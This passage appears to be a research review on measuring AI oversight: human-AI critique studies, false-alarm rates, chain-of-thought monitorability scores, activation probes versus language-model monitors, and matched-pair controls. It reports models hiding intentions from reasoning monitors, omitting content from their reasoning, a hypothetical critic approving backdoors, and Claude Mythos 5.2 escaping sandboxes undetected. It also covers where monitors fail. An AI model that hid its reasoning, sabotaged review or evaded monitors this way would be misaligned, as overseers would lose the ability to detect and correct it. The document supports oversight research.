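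When researchers use the same noisy scores to pick the better of the person and the AI and to make the comparison, the baseline is slightly too strong. This bias is largest when the person and the AI perform about equally, so it is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54.

The same researchers updated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), using AI agents to find studies and extract data. Across 420 papers, people working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The first figure comes from 1,955 results and the second from only 171, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task.

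### Giving people only the cases the AI finds hard

One of the clearest positive results also comes from dividing the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. The AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used agreement between runs as the measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

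The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance on the hard sentences. Showing people the AI's reasoning and verdict helped when the AI was right but made them less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations worked best, raising their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly without lowering it on the others. When people had this help, the combined system was 91.3% accurate.

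Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because the people with quotations took part in a later round and some had already done the task. In a third round, people working without assistance had improved so much that the combined system scored 90.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy.

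Passing cases from an AI to people improves accuracy only when the people are right and the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found this in 8.9% of cases, so even perfect routing could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. Simply combining the human and AI judgements added 0.4 points.

### False alarms

A critic that objects to everything will catch every error, so a critic's catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate on sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports both rates for several AI reviewers of scientific code. Each caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean samples. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 defects but also rejected 40 clean samples. At those rates, if one submission in ten were defective, about five of every six rejections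 would be mistaken.

The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol anyway. In their automated pipeline, a false rejection requires one more attempt and one more review. It would take much more work if a person had to investigate each objection.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found nearly the opposite balance in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes that were written by AI agents and had passed a benchmark's tests. Stronger tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 of the changes were wrong. Across all models and effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong changes and 9% of the correct ones. The best setting still accepted 45% of the wrong ones.

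Pooling several critics catches more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), pooling raised the share of errors found from 71.6% to 83.3%. But pooling also collects every critic's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (2026) argues that as AI reviewers produce more objections, the hard part becomes deciding which ones are justified.

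Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists check 2,960 criticisms of real papers. Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 60.0% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than that reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. They were limited to five points per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, and this may have helped them by excluding weaker points. The study did not test people working with the AI.

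A critic's false-alarm rate doesn't show how many of its false alarms people will believe. To measure that, researchers can show reviewers correct work with a convincing but false critique and compare their verdicts with those of reviewers who see the same work without the critique. CriticGPT's test with people can't measure this, because all the code in it contained a known error.

### Planted errors and natural ones

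Researchers plant errors so that they know what a critic should find. Contractors rating CriticGPT's critiques also agreed with each other more when they could check the critiques against a description of a planted bug. But critics may do better on planted errors than on real ones. Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with natural errors.

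The choice of errors biases both figures. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained planted bugs, and it learned to ignore kinds of error that were rare among them. A contractor had already noticed the natural errors, which favours people. In Shen and colleagues' study, the benchmark's tests had already removed the easier errors, which put the reviewers at a disadvantage.

Natural errors are also harder to label. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the failing test may check something that wasn't part of the original request. An AI reviewer that accepted one of these changes might have been right.

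Planting an error changes the text, so a critic may react to the edit rather than the error. A good control is a harmless edit of similar size. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a test of this kind on 133 accepted papers. Automated reviewers gave papers with serious scientific errors about the same scores as papers with superficial edits. A benchmark that counts only whether a review mentions the error could miss this problem.

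### Would a second look have been enough?

Even a critique with useless details can prompt a reviewer to look again, spend more effort or suspect an error.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor lowered the rating that much for only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. Some of the 18-point difference may come from CriticGPT selecting worse answers rather than from its critiques helping reviewers. Giving the flagged answers to a second reviewer without the critique would separate the two effects.

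McAleese and colleagues think contractors missed planted bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews than the models, even though they spent about 50 minutes on each program. A fair control would therefore ask unaided reviewers for as many comments as the model makes.

Most of the apparent gain from critiques can come from the extra human effort they involve. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer school mathematics questions, then had others critique pairs of answers, and others critique pairs of critiques. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for a single answer to 90.6% at the last stage. But that stage uses about five people's work, and a vote among five independent answers scored 81.8%. This stronger baseline reduced the gain from about 24 points to about 9. On civil service exam questions, it reduced the gain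 from about 16 points to about 2.

They also tested people on AI answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.8% alone, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.3%, and people who judged pairs of the model's critiques scored 70.3%. With only 64 questions, the seven-point lead over the model amounts to four or five questions and could be chance.

When the reviewer is an AI, researchers can compare the critique with a bare instruction to try again. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), telling small models that their answer was wrong produced small, inconsistent gains, some of which came from ruling out one option on multiple-choice questions. A more demanding comparison is with an ordinary critic. *ToolRM* (2025) reports that a specially trained critic raised a model's accuracy by 11.4 points over no critic, but by only 2.0 points over the same critic before training.

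Critiques add less to AI judges than those headline gains suggest. In *RTLC* (2026), better prompting and combining several verdicts raised a judge's accuracy by 13.1 points, while a final critique step accounted for 0.9. Writing a critique first can also mislead a judge. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judges generally produced better training results when they gave their verdict before writing a critique, possibly because weaker judges' verdicts follow their own mistaken critiques.

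### Keeping a person in the loop

Even if the model scores higher alone, a company may need a person to make the decision because the law requires it or someone must be accountable for the outcome. The person alone is then the right baseline, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, and a critic that improves that person's verdicts is useful. Comparing the assisted person's score with the model's own score still shows how much accuracy the company loses by having a person decide.

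A reviewer's signature provides little accountability if the reviewer can't check the work, and *READY or Not* (2026) warns that required human oversight can then give false assurance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that reviewers who get a persuasive explanation with the answer might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of human review.

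Distrust of the model is a different reason to keep people involved. Jain and colleagues point out that a future model might scheme and sabotage the review. A high score on ordinary errors is weak evidence that it wouldn't. Suppose an AI reviewer is right about 98% of ordinary code changes but would knowingly approve a backdoor. Adding a person who lowers accuracy on ordinary changes to 96% could be worthwhile if that person often catches the backdoor.

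It is unclear whether people would notice if a critic deliberately ignored a serious flaw. The critics that Saunders, McAleese and Jain tested made honest mistakes, and people already relied too much on the fact-checker's wrong verdicts. A direct test would compare reviewers working alone with reviewers using a critic that deliberately ignores a serious flaw and fills its review with minor complaints. If the reviewers with the critic do worse, as they might, the company should keep the human reviewer and either drop the critic or use one from an unrelated model.

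Companies that already require human approval could collect evidence during ordinary work by asking reviewers to record a verdict before and after seeing the critique. If a reviewer's final verdict almost always matches the AI's, even when the AI later proves wrong, the reviewer is approving its decisions without checking them.

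## What does a monitor gain from reasoning text or activations?

People can't review everything AI agents do, so companies often have one AI model monitor another. The monitor sees the agent's actions and outputs, and it may also get the agent's reasoning text or a probe's reading of the agent's activations.

The value of adding reasoning text or activations is how much better the monitor performs than when it reads only actions and outputs, with equally careful instructions in both cases. A useful measure of performance is recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags.

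### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Accuracy is a poor measure when harmful cases are rare. Suppose a company handles a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A monitor that flags nothing is right 99.9% of the time. One that catches 550 of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones is right only 99.0% of the time, although it is far more useful.

A monitor, like a critic, can catch more just by flagging more. Researchers therefore compare recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor wrongly flags. Even a 1% rate is high in this example, because it produces 9,990 false alarms a day and only about one flag in 19 is real.

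AUROC can hide this problem because it covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all traffic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to spot conversations where an AI's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best one caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations.

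Measuring recall at a 1% false-alarm rate requires many harmless test cases. One of the study's six test sets has 86 conversations, only 43 of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm there gives a rate of 2.3% and exceeds the limit.

### Reading the reasoning

Reasoning text greatly improves detection on some tests. In the simulated agent tasks of *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025), monitors that read only the agents' reasoning detected about 96% to 98% of malicious behaviour, while monitors that read only the actions detected 8% to 20%. These figures are for agents that had not been told to hide their intentions. When agents were told to hide them, the advantage varied widely between models.

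GPT-4o mini, a small model, detected about 96% from the reasoning alone, more than GPT-5 detected from the actions, so the gap doesn't come from using a better monitor to read the reasoning. GPT-4o mini with only the reasoning also beat GPT-5 with both the actions and the reasoning. Researchers who only test a monitor on reasoning alone may therefore overestimate how much adding reasoning to an existing action monitor would help.

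A monitor that reads an agent's private doubts and discarded ideas may also flag more harmless agents. The agents in such tests misbehave because researchers tell them to, so their reasoning can reveal the misbehaviour simply by repeating the instruction, while an agent that drifts into misbehaviour may never write down a plan.

Reading only the reasoning was also cheaper. Monitoring 100 runs cost $0.041 when GPT-4o mini read only the reasoning and $3.64, about 90 times as much, when GPT-5 read everything. Reading fewer tokens accounted for only about a tenfold saving, and the rest presumably came from using a cheaper model.

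### What monitorability scores measure

A large gain on one generation of models may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on how developers currently train models. It cited work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on how training can make reasoning text reflect a model's decisions less faithfully. Researchers have since developed scores to track how much a model's reasoning reveals.

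In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to evaluate monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types of test from the same work. In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer. A process test checks whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed for the task, such as which theorems the model applied. An outcome-property test checks whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response.

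The main score, described in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), multiplies recall by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor with 90% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is close to guessing.

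Intervention tests need a further correction, because a model given a hint might have reached the same answer without it. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint must then have caused at least 60 of every 80 such answers, or 75%. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that divides by this share:

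score = share of hinted answers the monitor attributes to the hint / smallest share the hint must have caused

The score can't exceed 1. If the monitor attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint, it scores 0.6/0.75 = 0.8. If it attributes all of them, it scores 1, because the formula doesn't penalise false alarms. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's score that does penalise false alarms, using one check on prompts without the intervention and another on prompts with it.

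Choosing the questions can bring back the selection trap. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* keeps only cases where the intervention changed the model's output at least 5% of the time. With few runs per question, a difference that small can easily arise by chance, and a monitor that correctly finds no influence is then marked wrong. Guan and colleagues added "cross-fit filtering" to make the estimates less sensitive to such noise. Cross-fitting generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another.

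*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring the reasoning text itself on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything the model needed to reach its answer). The paper offers these scores as early warnings and does not test whether the reasoning is honest.

A monitor can score high on any of these measures even when the uplift is zero. OpenAI's tests withhold the final answer from the monitor, so they can't show whether reading that answer would have been enough. The study of looped models tests monitors on reasoning only, actions only, and all messages, which makes the right comparison possible. Subtracting the actions-only score from the all-messages score gives the uplift from everything in the record besides the actions.

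The word "monitorability" can cause confusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. By that definition, an agent whose actions reveal everything it is doing is highly monitorable even if its reasoning gives a monitor no further information.

### Is the advantage shrinking?

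In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. By November, it was predicting that their reasoning would become harder to monitor as models grew more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) bases this prediction on two proxies: how much a model can do without writing down its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes.

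Models that were better at predicting text before further training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture had the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction, which suggests that ordinary progress in training will keep increasing what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could also increase models' control over what they wrote.

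AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports similar trends from pre-release tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; the previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

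OpenAI acknowledges that both proxies are imperfect. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases where a model needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, but a monitor couldn't tell from that reasoning what had influenced the model. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the monitorability test. Davies and Bearman avoid relying on a single proxy by breaking monitoring into a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator, so developers can look for the earliest one to fail.

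More direct measurements also indicate that reasoning text is probably becoming less informative. According to the Chinese report, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was markedly less monitorable than that of earlier models, and Google DeepMind found a decline in Gemini 4 Argon. The advantage of reasoning text over actions may not be shrinking, though, because monitors that read only actions may be getting worse too.

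AISI tested a monitor that saw only models' actions by telling the models to escape simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested lacked its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. Including those runs, about 16% ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

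A 45% rate of undetected escapes depends on both how often the model escapes and how often the monitor misses an escape. Suppose a monitor misses 60% of successful escapes. If one model escapes in 20% of its attempts and a later one in 75%, undetected escapes rise from 12% to 45% of attempts, even though the monitor is just as good at spotting them. Researchers who want to track how well monitoring works should report escapes and missed escapes separately.

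The uplift from reasoning could grow while monitoring gets worse, if the actions-only baseline falls further than recall with reasoning. For example, if recall falls from 60% to 40% with actions alone and from 95% to 80% with reasoning added, the uplift rises from 35 to 40 percentage points, but the monitor with reasoning misses four times as many harmful cases. Developers therefore need to publish both recall figures for each new model, measured with the same monitor at the same false-alarm rate.

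The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitorability in three model organisms whose reasoning had become less revealing, and on ordinary models it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. Predicting a response is useful if the monitor can stop it in time. But reasoning that only predicts the response adds nothing for a monitor that already has it, so researchers still need to measure how much reading the reasoning improves on reading outputs alone.

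### Probes against language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe with monitors that read only the text. The probe used activations from one layer of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. It was an attention-based probe, the type that Kantamneni and colleagues had added to their baselines for SAEs. The text monitors were Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which the researchers either prompted to judge each conversation or fine-tuned on the probe's training data.

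The probe did better than the 1-billion-parameter models and about as well as the medium-sized ones. The largest prompted models, including Llama 3.3 70B itself, had a higher AUROC than the probe. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, 12 percentage points more than the best probe. A laboratory that could afford to run a large monitor on every conversation would therefore catch fewer high-stakes conversations if it switched to a probe.

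The ranking changed when the researchers also trained the probe on examples from the test datasets. As few as 32 examples improved it considerably, and with enough of them it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. But the researchers acknowledge that they didn't fine-tune the language models on those examples, so the result compares a tuned probe with a baseline that didn't get the same tuning.

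Tillman and Mossing had earlier found that some probes on GPT-4o beat prompting without such a correction. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the difference partly to having optimised their own prompts extensively, and partly to Tillman and Mossing having trained their probes on data closer to their test data. Some of the advantage reported for probes may therefore come from comparing them with weak prompts.

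### What a cheap filter is worth

The best argument for probes is that they need little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe needs about a million times less than language-model monitors of similar accuracy, because the monitored model has already produced the activations. Only whoever runs that model gets this saving, since an outside company would have to run a model of its own to get activations.

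If a language-model reviewer costs a tenth of a cent per conversation, reading the million daily conversations in the earlier example costs $1,000. The probe costs a tenth of a cent for all of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate and with the study's recall figures, the reviewer catches 550 harmful conversations and the probe catches 430, so the extra 120 catches cost about $8 each.

The comparison changes if people investigate every alarm at $1 each. The probe's 10,420 alarms bring its total cost to about $10,420, or $24 for each harmful conversation caught. The reviewer's 10,540 alarms bring its total to $11,540, or $21 per catch. Although the probe is a million times cheaper to run, it costs more per catch because most of the money goes on investigating false alarms.

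A probe makes more sense as a filter that decides which conversations a better monitor will read. For a two-stage system,

recall = share of harmful cases the filter passes on × share of those the reviewer flags

In the table, the company can review only 100,000 of the million conversations. Suppose a list of suspicious keywords sends the reviewer 70% of the harmful conversations, the probe sends it 90%, and the reviewer flags 55% of the harmful conversations it receives.

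| How the company chooses what to review | Reviewer's daily cost | Harmful conversations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $1,000 | 550 |
| A random tenth | $100 | 55 |
| The tenth ranked highest by keywords | $100 | 385 |
| The tenth ranked highest by the probe | $100 | 495 |

The probe yields 440 more catches than random selection but only 110 more than keyword filtering. The keyword comparison is fairer, since any company would filter somehow. Compared with reviewing everything, the probe saves $900 but yields 55 fewer catches. If the reviewer uses the same threshold throughout, no filtered system can raise more false alarms than reviewing everything.

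McKenzie and colleagues measured a real system of this kind. It sent the conversations for which the probe's scores were least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B worked as well as having that model read all of them. Across different monitors, the system typically matched a monitor's performance with a third to a half of the computing. This saving is useful but far less than a millionfold, because the language model still accounts for nearly all the computing.

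Some combinations of a probe and a language model were also more accurate than either alone, even when the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But combining almost any two imperfect monitors can help, so researchers would also need to average two different text-only monitors to show that activations were responsible for the gain. Adding the probe didn't improve on the best monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, when it read everything.

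The rule for choosing uncertain cases may not transfer to real traffic. The rule picked conversations near the middle of the probe's ranking, which works when half of them are high-stakes, as in the test sets. If only one in a thousand is harmful, the middle of the ranking is full of obviously harmless conversations, and the doubtful ones are near the top.

Developers already use probes as filters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic first with activation probes, then with a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and finally an automated investigation. A developer could measure what the probes add to such a system by replacing them with a filter that uses less compute and replaying the same traffic.

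Nobody reviews the conversations that the filter in a two-stage system drops, so the system's records don't show which harmful ones it missed. The company in the example could review a random sample of the dropped conversations, but the probe drops 900,000, of which only 100 are harmful, so a sample of 9,000 would contain about one. Planting known harmful conversations in the traffic takes less work, but they have to resemble real ones.

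### Surface cues and matched pairs

Surface cues can inflate a monitor's score. When McKenzie and colleagues first prompted GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too heavily on particular words. They then had it generate a situation first and write messages to fit. They also trained a classifier on word counts alone and removed examples that it could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

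A classifier that counts words is a good baseline for the finished monitor. If it gets an AUROC of 0.90 on a test set and a probe gets 0.92, most of the probe's score is not evidence that the probe recognises danger.

Differences in topic cause the same problem on a larger scale. If all the harmful test cases are about hacking and all the harmless ones are about cooking, a monitor can tell them apart by topic alone. Artificial scenarios can cause this problem too. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. If researchers take harmful cases from such tests and harmless ones from ordinary use, a monitor that reads the reasoning can tell them apart by looking for remarks about being tested. To prevent this, researchers need harmless cases from the same artificial scenarios.

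Dropping unclear cases makes every monitor look better. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7, so their test sets lack the borderline cases that a deployed monitor would have to judge. Comparisons between monitors may still hold, but the monitors could have lower recall on real traffic than on these test sets.

The best control for surface cues is a matched pair, two cases that are as similar as possible except for the property the monitor should detect. For example, an agent deletes a folder of old backups in both cases, but one user asked it to delete them and the other asked it to keep them. A monitor that only looks for deletions will give both cases the same score. Researchers can then calculate

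pair accuracy = pairs where the harmful case scores higher / all pairs

with ties counting as half, so that guessing gives 0.5. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 on a mixed dataset and a pair accuracy of 0.60 owes most of its success to differences that the pairs removed.

The two cases in a pair can also share the property and differ only in the cue. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors and wondered whether this was wrong. The probe classified it as high-stakes. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes, so that word had caused the false alarm. A monitor should pass both kinds of test, because one that gave every case the same score would always pass this second kind.

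The same method can isolate what reasoning text contributes. If two runs contain identical actions but only one agent intended harm, a monitor that sees only actions must score 0.5 on the pair, and a monitor that also reads the reasoning can score higher only because of that text. Such pairs overstate the benefit in ordinary use, where harmful actions usually look at least slightly different from harmless ones. Researchers therefore also need unpaired cases to estimate how many more problems a deployed monitor would catch by reading the reasoning.
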